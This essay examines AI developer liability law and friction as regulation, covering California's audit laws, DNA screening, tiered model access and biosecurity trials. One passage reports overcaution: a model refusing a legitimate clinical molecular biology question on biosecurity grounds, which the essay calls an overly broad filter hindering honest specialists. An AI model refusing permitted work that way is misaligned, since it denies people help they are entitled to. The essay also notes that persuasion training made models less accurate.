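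Suing over false statements has proved even harder. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Walters also had no losses to show. The warnings cost OpenAI almost nothing and didn't make ChatGPT more accurate, but they helped defeat the lawsuit.

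### What survived in California

California has legislated more on AI than most states, but it has done little to make developers pay victims. Its most direct change is a law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, 2025). Defendants can still argue that the model didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and those arguments were already the main obstacles for victims.

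California's best-known AI safety law, SB 53, relies on disclosure. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that relied more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that SB 53 caps financial penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. They still approve of California's choice of disclosure over liability.

Newsom signed two laws on private auditors in September 2026. The first, SB 813, began as a proposed safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it meets a condition. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version would have given a developer certified by an approved private body a defence against suits for personal injury or property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm through intentional misconduct.

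The enacted law does not include that defence. Its text, reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can tell the jury that it passed an audit, but the jury can still find against it. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable either. Nobody has to hire an auditor, and the state has until January 2028 to decide which organisations qualify as "independent verification organizations".

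The second law regulates auditors and contains no safe harbour, according to the full text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They must report each deficiency they find to the company, suggest fixes where appropriate, and keep their records for ten years.

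Audit reports may help victims more than developers. If a developer ignored an auditor's warning and the predicted accident happened, a victim who obtained the report would have strong evidence of negligence. A developer might respond by ordering narrower audits, or none where the law allows it.

Fathom, the group that promotes licensed private auditors, developed SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which analyses a draft from that summer, lists AI safety organisations in favour and technology trade associations against. The philanthropic Omidyar Network (2026) backed both bills as a lasting framework for safety and accountability. The Office of Senator McNerney, who authored SB 813, presented it as a voluntary scheme that California needed because the federal government was unable or unwilling to act.

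### Proposals to add or remove liability

Congress has considered bills to expand and to limit AI developers' liability, but had passed none of them by autumn 2026. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Its sponsors argue that AI companies should face the same incentives as other manufacturers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails. Lummis reasons that a professional who knows a tool's limits should be responsible for using it.

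Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state law, could matter more than either bill, because nearly all the claims against developers rest on state law. President Trump and many technology companies want a single national standard and say fifty sets of rules would slow American developers. State attorneys general from both parties object that pre-emption would remove the only protections Americans have without Congress replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state tort law, but in March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law.

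The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has advised the White House, made a fuller case for such protection. Under his plan, the government would license competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined and passed would be safe from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for a model that escaped its control. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims can't sue. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a model may write a fraudster's words rather than just carry them, and its developer can train it to refuse.

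Ball suggested that the protection might shrink or end once the damage passed a threshold such as $500 million. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have done the opposite: as it stood in April 2026, it shielded frontier developers specifically from liability for very large harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. The shield would have covered developers that published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks and avoid conflicting state rules. Anthropic opposed it because it thought transparency should come with accountability. Publishing reports costs a large developer very little, so the bill would have removed much of the financial reason for care where the potential damage is greatest.

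### Harm across borders

All these laws assume that the court has jurisdiction over the company being sued. AI services often come from another country, and Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this makes even small claims difficult. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a bribery scandal, but he did not go ahead. He would first have had to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied.

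Supply chains also complicate liability. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives a patient harmful advice, the patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company. The American developer may be the only one of the two that could pay a large award, but its responsibility is unsettled.

The European directive partly solves this by giving victims someone closer to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's official representative are also liable, and if neither exists, so is the firm that stores and ships the product. This works well for physical goods. A model that users reach over the internet may have no importer or warehouse, so a European victim may depend on the developer having a representative or a subsidiary in the EU. A victim who wins in Europe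 against a company with assets only in California must ask an American court to enforce the judgment, and no treaty obliges the court to do so.

Tran considers alternatives modelled on the compensation schemes for nuclear power and vaccines, which pay victims from pooled or public money without lengthy arguments about fault. She doubts that governments competing over AI would agree on such a scheme, and she asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology that, unlike vaccination, may not clearly benefit the public.

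### Harms that nobody could recover for

Some harms currently give nobody a legal claim. Courts compensate injuries, and a near miss may injure no one. Society-wide harms such as election interference don't give any one voter the individual injury that a court requires. Victims also have no practical claim if they can't discover that AI played a part.

In European countries that keep the defence for undiscoverable defects, people hurt by a danger that science could not have detected have no claim under the directive. A business that loses money because of somebody else's AI system may have no claim under it either, and American tort law usually does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses. Such a business can recover only under a contract or some other law.

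In a catastrophe, victims with valid claims might still go largely unpaid. A developer that could raise $50 billion to settle claims for $1 trillion of damage would pay each victim five cents on the dollar, before legal fees. The European directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't make AI developers carry insurance.

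## How does making an act slower or costlier regulate it?

Friction works before anyone is hurt, whereas liability takes effect only afterward. In the formula for law-breaking, friction is *c*, the effort the act itself requires. When a government raises *c*, the people with the least to gain from the act drop out first, and no court has to decide who caused the harm.

### Who drops out

Suppose a company sells a chemical that has many ordinary uses and a few dangerous ones. It has 100,000 honest customers, and another 1,000 people would like to misuse the chemical. The government makes the company check every customer's identity and employment, and the time and trouble this takes each customer is equivalent to a $200 fee. Of the would-be misusers, 900 expected to gain less than $200, so they give up. The other 100 expect to gain more and get through the check, with false papers if necessary.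 5,000 honest customers also give up because they don't need the chemical enough to go through the check.

Honest customers bear nearly all the cost. The 95,000 who remain spend $200 each, or $19 million in total. If the 5,000 who gave up valued the purchase at $100 on average, they lose another $500,000. Stopping one misuser therefore costs about $21,700, so the check is worth having only if the average misuse it prevents would have done more harm than that.

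The 100 people with the most to gain may also intend the most harm. If each of them would do $1 million of damage and each of the other 900 would do $10,000, the check stops 90 percent of the misusers but prevents only 8 percent of the damage. The check still leaves the police with 100 people to look for instead of 1,000, which is the advantage Cheng saw in the steel mailbox.

If someone wrote software that filled in the forms and produced convincing employment records, so that passing the check cost only $2, the check would stop 1 percent of the people who used to give up. This calculation uses the table's assumption that their gains were spread evenly between zero and $200.

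| | Check costs everyone $200 | Everyone uses the software | Only misusers use the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers stopped | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Honest customers turned away | 5,000 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Cost to honest customers | $19.5 million | $0.2 million | $19.5 million |
| Cost per misuser stopped | $21,700 | $22,200 | $2.2 million |

If everyone uses the software, the check does almost no good but causes almost no trouble. It is much worse if only the misusers use it, because honest customers still have the trouble of a check that no longer works. The government could make the check a hundred times more demanding, but anyone without the software would then face $20,000 worth of trouble.

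### What a delay adds

Like a fee, a delay discourages people, but it also gives them time to change their minds. Some people want to do harm only briefly. A man who would pay $1,000 for a gun during a quarrel may not want one at all a few days later. A delay also gives other people time to step in. The police can finish a background check, or a bank can call a customer who is about to send her savings to a fraudster.

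A delay does little to stop patient criminals who plan carefully, because they can start earlier, unless the act benefits them only if it is fast.

### Slowing everyone by the same amount

Some share trading is profitable only if it is fast. If a pension fund wants more shares than any one exchange has for sale, its broker splits the order among several exchanges, and the pieces arrive at slightly different times. A high-frequency trader, whose computers react within millionths of a second, can see the first purchase, buy shares on the other exchanges before the rest of the order arrives, and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

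Ohm and Frankle's *Desirable Inefficiency* describes how an exchange called IEX uses a delay to counter fast traders. Every electronic message to or from IEX passes through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable, coiled in a box the size of a shoebox in New Jersey. The trip takes 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). By the time a fast trader learns of a purchase at IEX, the rest of the buyer's order has reached the other exchanges.

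The stock exchange IEX imposes the same delay on everyone. The delay hardly matters to a fund that will hold the shares for years, but it destroys a high-frequency trader's profit. IEX therefore doesn't have to define unfair trading or catch anyone doing it. High-frequency traders object that IEX itself is behaving unfairly.

IEX could have programmed the same delay into its software for much less money, but a programmer can quietly change software. An inspector can trace a cable and time the signals that pass through it. Because every message must pass through the cable to arrive, there is also no need for a separate check that each trader has waited.

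Ohm and Frankle call a design "desirably inefficient" if it does a basic job more slowly or expensively than it could, in order to solve a related problem involving human values. At IEX, a stock exchange, the basic job is to match buyers with sellers, and the related problem is to treat them fairly. An economist would call IEX's coil, which delays orders, an efficient solution to the fairness problem. Ohm and Frankle accept this, and say they use "inefficient" as a computer scientist would.

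Other designs slow people down according to how often they try something. A phone that makes its user wait after several wrong passcodes barely inconveniences an owner who mistypes once or twice, but it slows a thief who has to guess. At one guess a second, the thief could try all one million six-digit codes in less than 12 days, but at one an hour he would need 114 years. Some owners will still lock themselves out and some thieves will guess correctly, so the manufacturer has to choose a delay that keeps both risks tolerable.

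Ohm and Frankle see this adjustability as an advantage over a ban, which a government can only impose or lift. They suggest making facial recognition services wait about four minutes before identifying anyone, as if the request had to travel to Mars by radio. A stalker could then no longer learn a stranger's name as she walked past. But someone watching a child in a playground could wait four minutes, so the government might choose a delay of hours. People could still use the service to sort their holiday photographs. Regulators could review the delay every six months as the technology changed.

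### Friction without a tax collector

Making people waste time or electricity can regulate a system in which nobody is in a position to collect a tax. Where a tax is possible, it seems better, because it raises revenue. Ohm and Frankle accept that the waste is real, and cite an estimate that people lose 150,000 hours a day to CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell humans from automated programs.

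In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that an email sender's computer should solve a small puzzle before the recipient's computer accepted the message. If each puzzle took ten seconds, someone sending 30 emails a day would use five minutes of computing time and hardly notice. A spammer sending a million a day would need about 116 computers running day and night. The recipient's computer could check the answer instantly, and nobody would have to collect money.

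The plan has the same weakness as the chemical company's check. Requiring computing time is a weak barrier to anyone who can get it cheaply, and spammers can hijack other people's computers to solve the puzzles. In 2004 Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton took this into account when they calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop many legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of email.

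Friction can also restrain the authorities. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, consider a system that photographs a car passing a red light, looks up the owner and posts a fine without human involvement. Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that the police would overlook some offences, so perfect enforcement could make those laws harsher than they intended. Hartzog and colleagues propose that a government which automates one stage of enforcement should keep people, and some inefficiency, in another, such as by having an officer review each photograph. This is an argument from principle, and the proposal has a drawback, since the officer would also let some dangerous drivers off.

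### Who chooses the friction?

In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue that designers of digital technology have removed too much friction because they treat speed and convenience as good in themselves. Their main example is the "I agree" button, which lets a customer accept a long contract with one click. Reading the contract would waste her time, since she can't change it. They suggest that a website might have to show her the most important terms and test whether she has understood them. They would use this requirement selectively, as towns do with speed bumps, because applying it to every contract would bring online business to a halt.

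They ask six things about any such measure: what kind of friction it is, what it does to the people who meet it, how the design produces it, what it is for, when it applies, and who decides. The last question matters because companies also add friction for their own benefit. On the iPhone they describe, a user could turn location tracking on with one touch, but had to read a warning and press a red button to confirm before turning it off. Apple has since added more detailed controls for individual apps.

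People don't always respond to friction as its designer expects. A label on TikTok that warns of sensitive content may persuade some viewers to skip a video but attract other viewers to it. Frischmann and Benesch complain that companies test such measures privately and seldom publish the results.

Warnings that interrupt people seem to work better than warnings that only inform them. In a 2008 laboratory study, Serge Egelman and colleagues sent 60 people fake emails that led to fraudulent websites. When the browser blocked the page until the user made a choice, 79 percent heeded the warning, but only one person heeded a warning that users could ignore.

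### Ordeals

Friction can also help a government decide who should receive a benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word "ordeal" for a burden that applicants must bear to qualify for a benefit and that helps nobody directly. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from the benefit and another would gain 10. If applying reduces each one's wellbeing by 11 units, the needier applicant still ends up 89 units better off, and the other doesn't apply because they would lose 1 unit overall. The government can then spend what it saves on people who need it more.

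This works only if the burden falls much more heavily on impostors, relative to what they gain, than on the intended recipients. Nichols and Zeckhauser give an example in which the intended recipients lose nothing. A government pays $5,000 a year to people who report an income of $1,000. The genuinely poor spend $2,000 on basic housing. Some recipients hide another $9,000 of income and live in better housing costing $4,000. If the government instead gives everyone $3,000 in cash and basic housing worth $2,000, the poor live exactly as before. The impostors get housing they don't want, so they gain less by cheating.

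Real ordeals are usually cruder. In health care they include long waits, travel and form-filling, as Eyal and Herlitz note. Zeckhauser, in *Strategic Sorting*, says waiting is the most common and that ordeals let a health system discourage wasteful use of subsidised care without quotas or higher prices. But they can also burden patients whose care isn't wasteful. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a girl with a brain infection whose public insurance would pay for her care only in hospital, though she preferred to be at home and home care was cheaper. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her, but Nichols and Zeckhauser still thought the rule might be efficient on average, since most very ill patients would choose the hospital anyway.

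Researchers tested an ordeal in an Indonesian programme of cash payments to poor families. In some villages families had to come and apply, while in others officials assessed households without an application. The payments reached poorer families where people had to apply. When the researchers moved the application site farther away, fewer people applied, and the payments were no better targeted at poorer families.

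### Guns and painkillers

The best evidence on delay comes from American laws that make people wait a few days between buying a handgun and collecting it. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2017) studied every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014. They compared states that changed their laws with states that did not, and found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

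Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a similar method for the years 1990 to 2013 and found no significant change in homicides. Gun suicides fell by 2 to 5 percent, and suicides by other means did not rise significantly. The two studies' findings are consistent on suicide, except for the size of the effect, but conflict on homicides.

This is roughly what one would expect if delay mainly stops impulsive acts, since many suicidal crises pass within hours or days, while some murderers plan ahead. A waiting period also doesn't delay people who already own a gun, which limits how much it can change either figure.

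Britain made it less convenient to buy large amounts of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, without imposing a delay. Since September 1998, pharmacies have generally sold it in packs of up to 32 tablets, and other shops in packs of up to 16. The rule limits what shops can sell, but a customer who wants more can go to another shop. Keith Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that in the 11 years after the limits began, England and Wales had about 765 fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning than expected from the earlier trend, a difference of 43 percent.

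Such a comparison can't rule out other causes. Oliver Morgan and colleagues (2007) studied a shorter period and also found that paracetamol deaths had fallen. But they thought the contribution of the new packs was unclear, because deaths from some other drugs, whose packs had not shrunk, had fallen too. Hawton and colleagues allowed for the general fall in suicide and still found most of the effect. Smaller packs probably saved lives, but the figure of 765 is only as accurate as the estimate of what would have happened without them.

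### Taxing trades

Taxes on financial transactions have been much less successful. Their supporters hope that a small charge on each trade will discourage short-term speculation, which they blame for sudden swings in prices, and leave long-term investors almost unaffected.

Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986, to 2 percent for a purchase and sale combined. Steven Umlauf (1993) found that about 60 percent of trading in the most popular Swedish shares then moved to London, where traders could avoid the tax. Swedish share prices did not become steadier. The government abolished the tax in 1991.

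France designed its 2012 tax to be harder to escape by charging 0.2 percent on purchases of shares in large French companies, wherever the buyer was. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann (2017) compared these shares with similar untaxed shares and found that trading fell by about a tenth. Some shares passed from short-term to long-term investors, as supporters had hoped. But the market did not work any better, and with fewer trades it became somewhat harder to buy or sell without moving the price.

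IEX's delay targets one way of making money, while these taxes fell on useful and harmful trades alike. The French tax even missed many of the fastest traders, because it applied only to shares buyers still held at the end of the day.

### Slowing down rumours

In 2017 and 2018, mobs in India killed people after false rumours of child kidnapping spread on WhatsApp, a messaging service. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. In April 2020, as people in Britain set fire to phone masts over a false rumour about COVID-19, WhatsApp tightened the limit so that users could forward a message that had already spread widely to only one chat at a time. Users could still reach many chats by forwarding the message again for each one, and the limit applied to true and false messages alike.

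Frischmann and Benesch cite WhatsApp's own figure of a 70 percent fall in the spread of such messages. Outsiders can't easily check this because the messages are encrypted. The figure counts forwarded messages, not beliefs or acts of violence, and it leaves out people who copied the text into a new message. Philipe de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) simulated an earlier version of the limit using data from public WhatsApp groups. In the simulation, the limit slowed false stories considerably but didn't stop the most contagious ones from reaching most of the network. Slower spread can still help if fact-checkers or the police use the extra time.

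### Sludge

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls excessive friction "sludge". In *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019), he notes that the American government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork in 2015, or about 40 hours for every adult, although businesses did some of it. He argues that sludge most harms people who are poor, sick, disabled or old, because they have the least time, money and energy to get through it.

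If Sunstein is right, ordeals can screen out the people who value a benefit most and let through those who value it less. Nichols and Zeckhauser's example assumes that applying is a burden of 11 units for everyone. Suppose instead that the burden is 120 units for an exhausted woman with a serious illness and only 5 for a healthy man who is good with forms. If the benefit is worth 100 units to her and 10 to him, he will apply and she won't.

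The American government made it harder to apply for disability benefits when it closed some of the local offices that take applications. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li (2019) compared areas that lost an office with areas that lost theirs later. The number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent in the areas around the closed offices, a larger drop than in applications, so the closures deterred many people who would have qualified. Applicants with little education were among the most affected.

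Friction can burden some people more than others. A speed bump is harder on a car with worn shock absorbers, and Frischmann and Benesch note that CAPTCHAs can shut out people with poor sight or cognitive disabilities altogether.

Sunstein accepts that some friction is useful because it can prevent fraud, protect privacy and give people time to reconsider a reckless decision. But he complains that officials seldom compare these benefits with the burden friction imposes. He recommends simplifying forms and automatically enrolling people the government already knows are eligible.

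Defenders of friction can also reply that the alternatives may be worse for the poor. If a hospital raised its prices instead of making patients wait, it would exclude people with no money, whereas everyone has the same 24 hours in a day. This argument is only partly convincing, because a cleaner who queues all morning may lose wages while a salaried lawyer does not. It is stronger for delays that require nobody's attention, such as the pause before a large bank transfer, than for travel and paperwork.

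Regulators can also let an institution bear the burden once for many people. In the chemical example, a university could pass the $200 check on behalf of 500 researchers, at 40 cents each. That would spare nearly all the honest researchers, but one who wanted to misuse the chemical would also get access for 40 cents, unless the university watched its own staff.

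## Which frictions does AI remove, and which are being placed on it?

The form-filling software in the chemical example is hypothetical, but Surden expected real technology to remove latent friction in the same way, because many new technologies are designed to save effort. One of his examples in 2007 was sequencing a stranger's DNA to find out which diseases she was likely to get. Sequencing a human genome then cost millions of dollars, which prevented this and gave lawmakers little need to forbid it. It now costs less than a thousand dollars.

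AI reduces the effort of reading, writing and expert searching. The law has implicitly relied on that effort in many places.

### Complaints, software flaws and persuasion

Anyone in the United States can complain to a public agency about a bank, but fewer people do because writing a complaint takes effort. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The study did not measure whether more people complained.

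Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that moves data across the internet. The project used to pay people who found security flaws in curl. Writing a convincing report took skill, so most people who had found nothing didn't bother. More than 15 percent of reports once described real flaws, but the share fell below 5 percent in 2025 as AI-written reports arrived. AI had reduced the effort of writing a report, which is *c* in the formula for law-breaking. Stenberg responded by reducing the benefit, *b*, when he stopped the payments in January 2026. This also took the reward away from honest researchers.

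AI can also find real flaws. In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA held the final of a competition for automated security systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A lot of old software has been safe mainly because searching it for flaws took an expert weeks. Cheaper searches help the owners of maintained software, but they also make software that nobody repairs easier to attack.

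Political campaigns have faced a similar limit. The law doesn't limit how many voters a campaign may talk to, but 100 canvassers who each hold 30 conversations a day would need about 11 months to reach a million people. An AI model can hold those conversations at the same time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, in which 19 models argued about political issues. Extra training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, but the methods that did this also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, though, and voters in a real campaign can end the conversation.

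### Why protection can disappear suddenly

Suppose a bank overcharges a million customers by $40 each. If complaining takes $50 worth of trouble, nobody complains. If the trouble falls to $45, still nobody complains, and the bank notices nothing. At $35, all million customers have a reason to complain. Real customers differ more than this, so the change would be less abrupt, but the number of complaints can still jump when many people stand to gain about the same amount.

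Surden explains that such losses are sudden because structural constraints tend to stop an act almost completely while it is difficult and hardly at all once it becomes easy. A law loses force more gradually, since the threat of a penalty still deters some people when enforcement weakens.

He suggests asking whether lawmakers would have passed a rule if the friction had never existed. The lack of a law doesn't show that anyone decided to leave people unprotected. Because friction blocks harmless acts along with harmful ones, a rule that replaces it can be narrower. In the bank example, most of the lost friction isn't worth replacing, because the customers really were overcharged. An agency might still want a rule against sending thousands of invented complaints.

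### What novices could do in a laboratory

Biological weapons are hard to build partly because expert advice is hard to get, but people can now get a great deal of it from AI models. The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about why an experiment has failed. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent.

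*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such advice helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus not known to cause disease.

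Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding compared with 55 percent, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn more about handling cells from watching someone do it.

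The trial shows that information alone did not remove most of the friction in mid-2025, but it can't rule out that AI gave useful help. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants were given a stocked laboratory, which a novice outside the trial would have to obtain, but they had only four hours of training in using AI. The models ran without the separate safety filters that developers often use, so those filters can't explain the poor results. The trial was partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, but the funders had no authority over its design.

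A later analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND suggests that bad advice was part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original study had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. These 29 may have been more capable to begin with, so better advice might not have helped the others as much.

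Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. But newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. This was a company's own test of professional research, with one attempt per task, so it provides little evidence about novices. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, likewise found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have repeated the novice trial with 2026 models,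 so it is unclear how much of the friction remains.

### Restricting what customers can ask for

While AI removes some frictions, companies and governments are adding others. The table shows the main ones that affect dangerous uses of frontier AI.

| Friction | Who imposes it | Who faces it | Does American law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to cyber and biological abilities | AI developers | Their customers | No |
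| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | Their customers | Only as a condition of federal research funding, in full from October 2027 |
| Registration of AI agents | Governments, with the agents' trading partners checking | Agents and the people who deploy them | No, it is a proposal |

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic now also use tiered access, which gives some customers more access than others.

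In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Anthropic offers its Fable models generally and restricts access to its Mythos models. In its June 2026 system card, a safety report covering both, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged the model to be below its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

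No American statute prescribes these tiers. Each company sets its own and can loosen them if a competitor takes its customers. Tiers have an advantage over removing the ability altogether, because people who defend software need to find the same flaws as people who attack it. A company can check a security firm once and then let the firm's staff work without interruption.

Honest but unvetted specialists still face this friction. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post on bede.im, describes asking several models about a method for removing human cells from patient samples so that doctors can look for infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four models that anyone can download, and a molecular biologist scored the best answers at 85 percent. The refusal cost half as much as one of those complete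 answers. The test used only one question and one judge, but it shows how an overly broad filter can hinder honest specialists. It is harder for outsiders to learn how many dangerous requests the filters stop, because only the company sees those requests.

### Why downloadable models escape these controls

A developer can control access because it normally runs the model on computers it owns or rents. Every request reaches the developer, which can ask who the customer is, check the request and the answer with separate software, and close the account.

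Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download them and run the model on other machines. The developer then sees no requests, has no account to close and can't recall the copies. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing it, but it can't enforce those refusals afterwards.

A restriction on the most capable closed models therefore lasts only until a downloadable model has the same abilities, which usually takes months. Publishing that model can remove the friction everywhere on the same day, an extreme case of the sudden loss that Surden described. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, and a cloud company could check who rents it, but nobody checks people who own enough of it.

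Delay still has some value. The owners of a power station's software can use a few months to repair flaws that users with restricted access have found. Delay helps less when nobody can fix the danger in the meantime, which is one reason biosecurity experts also want friction at a later, physical step.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make sequences to order. Under a screening system, the supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. This friction applies regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

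Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids began as a voluntary practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), scientists made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s. Many suppliers now follow a common industry protocol, but Gammack, an executive at one of them, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a customer, so a company that skips it may win the business. Gammack has an interest in seeing his competitors required to screen, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

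The American government first made screening a condition of research funding in 2024. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed the framework. A presidential order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it, and the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

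The new policy is still tied to federal funding but adds checks and penalties, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved, and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

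A university that breaks the policy can lose its funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to watch what their biologists order, which partly solves a problem with letting institutions pass a check on behalf of their staff.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. A future president can also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays scientists' comments to the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns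 Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and she also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis providers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027. A California bill, AB 1864, would impose similar requirements within the state.

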